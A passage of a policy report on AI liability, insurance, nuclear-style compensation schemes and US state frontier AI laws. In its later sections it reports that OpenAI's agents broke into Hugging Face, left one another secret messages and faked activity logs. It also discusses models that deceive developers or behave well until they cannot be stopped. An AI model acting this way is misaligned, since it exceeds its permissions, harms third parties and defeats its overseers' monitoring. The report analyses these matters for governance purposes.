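| Policyholder | Few enough to inspect, and able to learn from the insurer | Few, but they know far more than insurers about their models |
| Risk | Frequent losses, stable causes and quick claims | Rare disasters, models that change within months and suits that last years |
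| Insurer | Expertise, and enough of its own money at stake | Specialists with small limits |
| Market | The insurer can insist on safeguards without losing the customer | Developers can refuse and insure themselves |

Frontier developers may take too little care to prevent catastrophes, for several reasons. They are racing for market share, and their safety research also benefits rivals who did not pay for it. A disaster at one company could damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the damage. Trout also considers founders of young companies prone to overconfidence. Insurance has less to add for product faults such as an unreliable chatbot, because customers already punish careless companies for those.

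The type of risk is the biggest problem for insurers. Criminals who misuse a model are not the insurer's customers, so it cannot inspect them or raise their premiums. A new model can also make last year's assessment worthless. Large potential losses have one advantage, because an insurer that a single claim could ruin has a strong reason to inspect its customers closely.

Trout therefore proposes that legislators require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialist mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The requirement would exclude routine risks, and developers could not meet it with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. With only one insurer, a developer could not avoid an unwelcome inspection by switching to a laxer one. A single insurer would also have more reason to fund research. If a $50 million project cut expected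 claims by $20 million at each of five developers, it would save $100 million for an insurer that covered all five, but would not be worth funding for an insurer that covered only one.

The developers would own the proposed mutual, so they might prefer lenient inspections, although each would also have to help pay for the others' disasters. They would be reluctant to show their unreleased models to rivals' representatives. The mutual would have to set premiums without a loss history, as the insurers of the first nuclear plants did. It would also need a statute, so the proposal could not work faster than legislation. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from a larger market for AI insurance, although AIUC did not fund the article.

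### Would broad strict liability cost too much to insure?

Insurance also affects which liability rule makes sense. Many scholars favour strict liability for AI because victims may find it too hard to prove carelessness or a defect. The law professor Mark Geistfeld disagrees in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract Robinette reproduces on a torts blog. Geistfeld argues that many victims already have health insurance, so if the developer's liability insurer must pay for the same injuries, customers pay for cover twice, through their own premiums and through the price of the product.

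Suppose AI causes $100 million of injuries a year. If victims' own insurers pay and add 15% for administration, the total cost is $115 million. If the same injuries go through the liability system, with a dollar of legal and other costs for each dollar of compensation, the total is $200 million. Strict liability would then have to prevent about 43% of the injuries to bring its total cost below $115 million. Geistfeld accepts that it might prevent some injuries, but doubts that this would always justify the extra cost.

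His argument is strongest for common, moderate injuries. Health insurance pays nothing for grief or pain, and some victims have no insurance. Health insurers can often reclaim their costs from a victim's award, which removes part of the duplication. In a catastrophe, the victims' own insurers would face thousands of claims at once and might fail as well. Self-insuring would not remove the problem either, because developers would still try to recover expected damages through their prices.

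### Does exclusion weaken the pressure on developers?

Insurers' exclusion of AI risks probably increases the pressure that ordinary lawsuits put on the largest developers. A company that pays its own judgments keeps all the money it saves by preventing one. Insurers would otherwise probably have offered cover at a flat premium, which would have weakened the incentive to prevent judgments.

A start-up is different because it may not have enough money to pay damages. If its assets are $20 million, the safeguard in the first section's example would save it an expected $400,000 but cost $2 million. An insurer that covered the full $150 million and lowered the premium to reflect the reduced risk would give the start-up a reason to install the safeguard. Without cover, the start-up may skip the safeguard and leave victims unpaid. Lawyers may also decline to sue a company with neither money nor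 insurance, in which case the start-up would not even bear the cost of defending a suit.

Even Anthropic, like the start-up, could cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, and a $300 million safeguard would halve it. The safeguard saves society an expected $500 million, but a developer with $131 billion to lose saves only about $66 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. Insurance could correct this only if insurers could pay $1 trillion, and they can't. Excluding AI risks therefore removes little protection against catastrophes on that scale.

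Businesses that lose their insurance for AI risks may ask developers to cover some of their losses. After Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect customers of its AI tools from copyright claims, OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months, according to Trout and colleagues. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover customers' losses. A hospital chain that can no longer insure its chatbot could demand the same for injuries to patients. But CSIS observes that developers more often cap their liability and leave the remaining risk with the business, which may pass it on to consumers. A small clinic will usually have to accept the cap.

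Self-insurance also leaves developers to judge their own risks, as OpenAI did when it missed the warning signs before the July break-in. An insurer that excludes AI risks has no reason to send inspectors who might notice such signs.

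## Nuclear power and the limits of liability for rare catastrophes

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which created a liability system for nuclear power, an industry in which one accident could bankrupt the company responsible. The Act combines a limit on liability with compulsory insurance. Among the industries that *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) examines, nuclear energy is the closest parallel to frontier AI, and proposals for AI tend either to copy the Act's combination or to reject it.

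### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In March 1957 a federal study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover. Under ordinary tort law, a utility that caused such an accident would have gone bankrupt and left most victims unpaid. Victims might also have had to prove carelessness and, years later, that radiation had caused their cancer. Utilities and reactor makers were unwilling to risk their whole business on one plant. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that Congress wanted to assure compensation for the public and remove barriers to private investment. Congress relied mainly on federal licensing to make operators careful.

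The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums. After an accident, the money would come from these sources in turn:

1. The plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all large reactors share the remaining damage equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this raises about $15 billion.
3. The owners may have to pay a 5% surcharge, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
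4. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

Liability is also exclusive, in the sense that the operator's cover pays even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. Victims don't have to work out which company to blame, and insurers can put all their capacity behind one policy. Since 1966, operators have had to waive most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Winston & Strawn's *The Price-Anderson Act and the Three Mile Island Accident* (2013) describes this as strict liability for major accidents. Every other property and liability policy in the United States excludes nuclear accidents. Insurers are now excluding AI risks too, but no shared pool replaces the cover they remove.

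Under the pool, if an accident at one plant causes $10 billion of damage, the plant's insurer pays $500 million and reactor owners contribute $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The operator that caused the accident therefore bears little of the cost to the public. The owners of the other 94 reactors pay 94% of the bill, which gives them a strong reason to watch how their competitors run their plants.

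Critics call the limit a subsidy, because it lets the industry avoid paying for the worst accidents. The three-reactor Fukushima disaster of 2011 has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, so taxpayers or the victims would bear nearly half the damage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the European arrangements under the Paris Convention, which guarantee much less: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the participating states together.

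### Three Mile Island and peer inspection

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. Ordinary negligence law rarely covers losses of this kind.

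The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, roughly half the $140 million then available in the first layer. Claims for illness took much longer to resolve, and the last litigation ended in 2003. Some 2,000 residents blamed the release for cancers and other diseases, but the courts found too little evidence that they had received a harmful dose. The NRC also decided that the accident was not severe enough to trigger the waiver of defences, so the rule on major accidents remains untested.

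Over the Act's first 43 years, the insurance pools paid a total of $151 million in claims, according to the American Nuclear Society. That is good evidence that the system can handle small accidents. No American accident has yet required money from the shared pool.

The accident's main expense for the owner of Three Mile Island was cleaning up the reactor, which took more than a decade and cost about $1 billion, 14 times what the public received. The NRC responded by requiring every reactor site to carry insurance for stabilisation and decontamination, now at least $1.06 billion. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, is the only company that currently provides it.

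The utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the mutual requires its members to join INPO, which gives the inspectors unusual power over companies whose membership is nominally voluntary. The liability insurers also send their own engineers and share their reports and recommendations with the operators.

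Trout's best example of INPO's influence is Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where the utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sending the warnings to the company's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the NRC had already shut the plant in 1987 after discovering that operators were sleeping on duty, so INPO was adding to pressure that a regulator had created.

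It is therefore hard to say how much insurance improved nuclear safety. American reactors had far fewer serious problems by the late 1990s than in the early 1980s. But the NRC also tightened its rules during those years, and owners had learned from Three Mile Island that an accident could destroy a billion-dollar asset even if it injured nobody. Trout himself partly credits INPO's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of regulation. AI developers feel some of the same pressures, but they operate without a licence that an American agency could withdraw.

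### The judgment-proof problem

The limit on nuclear liability seems to reward carelessness, but every company's liability already has a limit, which is the amount it can pay. Suppose a firm worth $200 billion can spend $1 billion on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The chance falls by 0.0009, so the comparison is:

- Society's expected gain: 0.0009 × $5 trillion = $4.5 billion
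- The firm's expected gain: 0.0009 × $200 billion = $0.18 billion

The safeguard would save society more than four times what it costs, but it would save the firm less than a fifth of what it costs. A firm that responds only to liability would therefore not buy it. Even a firm worth $1 trillion would save only $0.9 billion, so it would not buy the safeguard either.

Trout's solution copies the nuclear model. Developers would be strictly liable for what Trout calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would cap this liability well above what a developer could pay by itself and require developers to insure up to the cap. Trout thinks a compulsory premium matters especially in AI, because the companies that most underestimate the danger may also move fastest and lead the industry.

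Compulsory insurance would help a developer worth much less than the cap, for the same reason it would help a start-up. A $200 billion cap changes nothing for the firm that is already worth $200 billion. The cap would have to exceed $1.1 trillion, roughly the capital of the entire American property and casualty insurance industry, before the $1 billion safeguard paid for itself. Trout argues that a cap much above $200 billion would mostly make developers do less rather than take more care, but that depends on whether an expensive and effective safeguard exists.

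An AI insurance policy would also be difficult to write. A radiation release happens at a known plant, and instruments can measure it. For AI, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over which events count as incidents and how much coverage each should receive. If a criminal combined two companies' models to plan an attack, it would be unclear which company's insurer should pay.

### Weil's remedy: charge for the near miss

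The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, rejects a cap on AI developers' liability. In his view, a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, whereas in AI it should be to prevent a catastrophe. He adds that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can require it, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that much stronger AI models behave as intended.

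He would first make developers strictly liable, on the grounds that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite. Courts generally apply this rule if an activity is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Frontier training is clearly uncommon, because very few companies can afford it. It is much more contentious whether the risk is large enough despite reasonable care.

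A developer might resist strict liability by citing *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the railway company wanted the chemical's manufacturer to be held strictly liable. A federal appeals court refused because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. OpenAI could make the same argument about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, since the monitoring system it adopted later would have raised an alarm in time. The argument would be weaker if a model caused harm despite every known safeguard, which is the case that worries Weil most.

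Strict liability alone does not help with the $5 trillion disaster, because the firm still cannot pay. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller incidents that reveal the same danger. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them, but the deception suggests that a similar system with more power could do far more harm. The court would charge the company for that larger risk as well.

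In the running example, the firm can pay only $200 billion of a $5 trillion loss, which leaves $4.8 trillion uncovered. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the uncovered expected loss is $4.8 billion. The punitive award that would make the firm bear this cost depends on how likely a warning incident is:

| Chance of a warning incident | Warning incidents per disaster | Punitive award needed for each | Can the firm pay? |
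|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | $480 billion | No |
| 10% | 100 | $48 billion | Yes |

With the $48 billion award, the remedy works almost perfectly in theory. If the safeguard lowers the risk by 90% and the court lowers the award to match, the firm's expected punitive damages fall by $4.32 billion. Together with the $0.18 billion it already saved, that makes $4.5 billion, which equals society's gain, so the firm buys the safeguard.

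The result depends on the court's estimate of a risk that nobody has observed. If the judge underestimated the risk tenfold, the award would be $4.8 billion. The safeguard would then save the firm only about $0.6 billion in all, and the firm would decline it again. If the judge overestimated the risk tenfold, the award would destroy the company. Weil accepts that courts would need much better ways to assess such risks, and wants safety researchers to develop them.

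Weil also concedes that punitive damages fail as a remedy if warning incidents are rare. By his calculation, 1,000 warning incidents for every catastrophe would let punitive damages address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, while ten would probably not be enough for the most extreme risks. The most dangerous models could easily produce few warnings, because a model that understood its situation might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. In that case, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as for medicines.

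### The constitutional limit on punitive awards

Awards on this scale are very hard to defend since *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), in which the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. If a warning incident cost its victims $10 million, the usual ceiling would be around $90 million, or 0.2% of the $48 billion the example requires. An incident would have to cause more than $5 billion in compensable damage for a $48 billion award to fall within the ratio.

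Some precedent supports counting harm that did not happen. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of only $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes that precedent difficult to use for AI. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all the victims of a $5 trillion disaster would be outside the lawsuit over the clinical trial.

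Punitive damages also normally require malice or reckless indifference. A developer that followed the best available practice might be strictly liable even though it showed neither.

A legislature could avoid some of these obstacles by replacing the punitive award with a civil penalty payable to the government, which can act for everyone at risk. The Constitution forbids fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offence, so defendants could still challenge the penalty. It would be easier to defend than a jury's award, though, because lawmakers could define the offence as creating a catastrophic risk and specify in advance how to calculate the penalty. Weil's remedy would then depend on a statute, so it would be no faster than other legislation.

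### Two ways liability can make a developer less safe

Ramakrishnan argues that liability for catastrophes can be harmful as well as weak. His main concern is that it discourages developers from investigating their own models. Suppose a model may have a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. If the developer has never looked for it, the flaw's victims have a 20% chance of proving what injured them, and the developer's expected liability is $20 million. If the developer has studied the flaw and left it in place, its own records raise that chance to 80% and its expected liability to $80 million.

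The developer benefits from looking for the flaw only if it can repair it for less than $20 million. If the repair would cost $50 million, society would be better off if the developer found and fixed the flaw, but the developer is better off not knowing. Punitive damages discourage looking even more, because the developer's records show that it knew about the danger. But the developer can also cite its research as proof of reasonable care, so liability does not always discourage looking.

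Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators can often require them to test. Ramakrishnan thinks AI's lack of a comparable regulator makes the problem worse. Weil's large awards for near misses could add to it. OpenAI would have had much less reason to tell Hugging Face and the public what its agents had done if admitting responsibility for the break-in had exposed it to a $48 billion award.

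The other danger begins after an accident, when a company expects to be unable to pay. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and expects to owe $100 billion in damages when a court decides its case in two years. If it behaves cautiously, it goes bankrupt and its owners get nothing. It could instead rush out a new model with these possible results:

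| Result of rushing | Chance | What the owners keep | Gain or loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large profit | 20% | $50 billion | $100 billion gain |
| No profit | 75% | Nothing | None |
| Second disaster | 5% | Nothing | $500 billion loss |

The owners gain an expected $10 billion by rushing, while society loses an expected $5 billion. A second disaster costs the owners nothing, because they were already going to lose the company. Ramakrishnan notes that even the prospect of a government rescue might not prevent the gamble, because the executives could still lose their wealth and positions.

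The Price-Anderson Act reduces this danger in the nuclear industry by limiting each reactor's contribution to the pool to $24.7 million a year. Paying the full share could take almost seven years, which slows compensation but makes it less likely that an accident at one plant will ruin the owners of another.

Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability gives a company near insolvency less reason to be careful than negligence does, because under negligence it can escape liability by taking care. He is right, but the difference can be small. In the running example, a firm that avoided all liability by installing the safeguard would save 0.001 × $200 billion, or $0.2 billion, instead of $0.18 billion. It would still refuse to spend $1 billion. Negligence has a larger advantage when a safeguard makes a disaster smaller but no less likely. A strictly liable firm that would go bankrupt either way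 saves nothing by reducing the loss from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. Under negligence, a firm that expects a jury to clear it because it took care could still save the full $0.2 billion.

### Ramakrishnan's change of view

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed government rules might be premature, because researchers understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he had concluded that such capabilities were emerging, although safety was still poorly understood. He points to OpenAI's June 2026 report that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and to the break-in at Hugging Face. He still defends negligence as the best form of liability, but no longer thinks liability can be the main way to govern the most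 dangerous models.

He suggests that legislatures could correct some of liability's bad incentives with new penalties:

| The developer's failure | Possible consequence |
|---|---|
| Did not discover and disclose an incident for which a plaintiff later wins damages | Extra damages, payable to the plaintiff or the government |
| Did not hire independent experts to investigate that kind of risk regularly | Extra damages |
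| Did not hire such experts, and caused a catastrophe | Officers and directors must pay compensation personally |
| Did not use a precaution that a comparable developer used, and caused a catastrophe | Penalties or extra damages, and personal liability for officers and directors |

In the example of the hidden flaw, an extra $300 million penalty for failing to investigate would remove the advantage of ignorance, because a 20% chance of paying $400 million has the same expected cost as an 80% chance of paying $100 million. But a plaintiff would still have to discover the harm and win a lawsuit before the penalty applied. Personal liability is a stronger threat to executives who might otherwise gamble with a failing company, although no executive could pay for more than a tiny part of a catastrophe.

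Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these penalties would be enough and wants officials or independent experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

### Weil's replies

*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes both Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence and his turn to regulation before harm occurs. Weil argues that courts usually ask narrow questions about carelessness. For example, after a driver in a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been safer. He expects courts to ask only whether an AI developer used established safety methods, even if those methods were inadequate for the model it chose to build.

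In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some models may behave dangerously in ways that current science can neither predict nor prevent. A plaintiff could not then name a reasonable precaution the developer had missed. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to use. He has found no AI developer that has defended itself by claiming its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent, and he thinks such a claim would invite punitive damages. This answer is persuasive for models that a company has released, but courts have much less experience judging whether a company should have trained a model at all.

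Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would avoid the question. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable however careful it had been. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule makes a similar comparison with human wrongdoing, but it would let a jury find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

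Weil's main argument about regulation is that experts disagree too much about AI's dangers to agree on rules. Liability does not require them to agree, because a developer that considers the risk small can proceed and pay if it is wrong. He also thinks companies have little reason to do more than a rule requires. Liability has these advantages when a company can afford to pay for the harm. But a developer that wrongly considers the risk of a catastrophe small will take too little care and be unable to pay for the damage.

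Some regulation needs less agreement than Weil supposes. An official can require a developer to test a model, report incidents and admit an outside inspector without knowing which safeguard would make the model safe. These duties would also produce the information courts need to estimate the risk behind a near miss.

The two disagree less about liability's limits. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that liability cannot make companies fund enough safety research that also benefits their rivals, and that it works poorly when the chain of causes is long. For example, if one developer publishes details that help competitors catch up, and a rival responds by rushing out a dangerous model, the victims could not realistically sue the first developer. Weil also expects strict liability in one country to push some development abroad, and doubts that damages would deter governments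 that build or use AI themselves.

### Harms that allow no second case

Judges develop the law of negligence from injuries that have already happened. Hand's ruling came three years after the barge sank, but other owners could use it to prevent later accidents. This method is reasonable when each accident is small enough that the company can pay for it and everyone else can learn from it. Three Mile Island did so little physical harm that the industry had time to create INPO and the NRC to change its rules.

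A large enough AI catastrophe would offer no such opportunity. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser disaster might still leave courts unable to function. If an AI system killed a million people, compensation at $10 million per death would total $10 trillion, 50 times what the firm in the example could pay. A judge could in principle stop a dangerous activity beforehand with an injunction, but would need convincing evidence of a harm that had never occurred.

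Legislatures usually wait for injuries too, as Congress did before it strengthened the drug laws in 1938 and 1962, but they can act earlier. The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2, 1957, more than three months before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant began generating electricity. Congress acted on an estimate of a possible accident. No American power plant had yet had one, so there were no victims who could sue for damages.

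## State frontier AI laws: how fast they came and what they require

State legislators have also tried to act before the first AI catastrophe. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which aimed to stop AI models from causing mass deaths or crippling public infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California enacted a weaker law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

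### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the bill would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. The audits would have begun in 2026.

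California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power. For later violations, the maximum was 30%. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected to this new liability, the shutdown requirement and identity checks on cloud customers.

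Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and Newsom signed it on September 29, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The bill at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the main safety duties in July, and legislators approved them in less than three months. In an interview that Schwarcz and Wolff quote, Wiener said SB 1047 was "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 was more focused on transparency.

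SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, as the National Law Review explains. Under section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code* and the sections around it, these large developers must:

- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, protect it from theft and manage the risks of using it internally
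- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

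SB 53 became weaker as it advanced. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. The new maximum equals about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. It applies only to penalties for breaking SB 53, so victims of a disaster could still sue for all their losses.

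### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature moved faster than California's at first. It passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Those changes reduced the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

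Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits and the framework requirement start in 2028, a year after the disclosure and whistleblower duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the maximum fines as $1 million and then $3 million.

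| Bill | Introduced | Governor's decision | In force | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed, September 2025 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
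| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | Signed, July 2026 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Capitol News Illinois reports an estimate from legislators that these states have about 20% of the American population but roughly 40% of the country's AI market. Developers sell the same models nationwide, so a rule in one large state can change practice everywhere. Illinois's audit requirement will probably reach every large developer in 2028, two years later than SB 1047's would have. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

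### What developers changed to comply

Large developers were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Developers also published system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results. SB 53 lets them put the required summaries in these cards. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it acknowledged that many developers already followed similar practices. That December, it published a framework specifically for SB 53, but this is weak evidence that the law made its models safer.

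The larger change is that a developer's promises are now binding. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. It can still weaken the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. KQED reports that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute recently warned that many developers were quietly abandoning safety commitments. SB 53's publication requirement makes this harder to do quietly, but doesn't prevent developers from dropping them.

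OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the best candidate for a case in which a state law affected the strongest models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its upcoming model Astra to have reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and paused some internal work until it had stronger security. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had called for halting development of a model at that level until adequate safeguards existed. Ignoring that promise could have been illegal under SB 53. But OpenAI made the promise before SB 53 contained any safety duties, and its agents had just broken into Hugging Face, both of which explain the pause better than a possible $1 million fine does.

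The duties that were new, such as the confidential summaries and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, are hard for outsiders to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### The first test of SB 53

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first major test of SB 53's reporting rule. At the same August 10 hearing, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

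Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. All three states define four kinds of critical safety incident in the same words, and three of those kinds require actual harm such as injury or death. For the fourth, the model must have:

1. deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
2. done so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour
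3. shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the hearing, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This finding makes the deception condition much easier to meet. The risk of catastrophe is still debatable, because the break-in injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is convincing. They object that the rule requires officials to already have the information needed to judge an incident, which a reporting rule should produce.

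Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill did cover a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument. Mandatory audits might have helped more. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor with legal powers would not have had to accept those limits.

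California also followed other states in investigating. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand by 15 states on August 3. Alabama, which has no frontier AI law, issued a subpoena by August 24, according to the Alabama Attorney General (2026). California served its own about five weeks later, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

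In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is correct, OpenAI may have broken its own framework. Proving that would be much simpler for the state than proving that the break-in was reportable.

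California sued OpenAI in mid-November for creating a public nuisance and making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state could have brought both kinds of claim before SB 53 existed. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

The break-in changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws. On that view, a year without penalties doesn't mean the law has failed, but the law needs to ensure that officials are told about incidents like this one.

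### Teenagers' self-harm: SB 243 against the lawsuits

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, was a separate bill by Senator Steve Padilla. Operators must publish and follow a procedure for conversations about suicide that includes referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

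| Date | Lawsuits | SB 243 | Companies' changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues | | Character.AI announces guardrails |
| January 30, 2025 | | Introduced | |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue | | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 29, 2025 | | Passed, awaiting signature | OpenAI launches them |
| October 13, 2025 | | Signed | |
| Late October 2025 | | | Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chat for teenagers |
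| January 1, 2026 | | In force | |
| January 20, 2026 | | | OpenAI launches age prediction |
| July 1, 2027 | | First annual reports due | |

OpenAI released parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, while SB 243 took 11 months from introduction to taking effect. By that measure, the lawsuit was about ten times faster. But the bill had already passed when OpenAI released the controls, so the company knew that regulation was likely. Garcia's lawsuit may also have helped produce the statute, since Padilla introduced the bill 100 days after she sued and she campaigned for it.

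SB 243 didn't require the most important changes. It doesn't ban open-ended chat or require operators to offer parental controls. Its extra protections apply only to users an operator knows to be minors, so it didn't strictly require age prediction either, and a company that detects more minors takes on more duties. The need to comply may explain the timing of OpenAI's age prediction launch, but it doesn't explain why the company chose that safeguard.

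Unlike lawsuits, the law has the advantage of covering companies nobody has sued, so even a small operator must prepare for conversations about suicide. Lawsuits more quickly changed the two companies under the most pressure, but the statute set a lower standard for all the others.

### Catastrophic risk: SB 53 against an absent judgment

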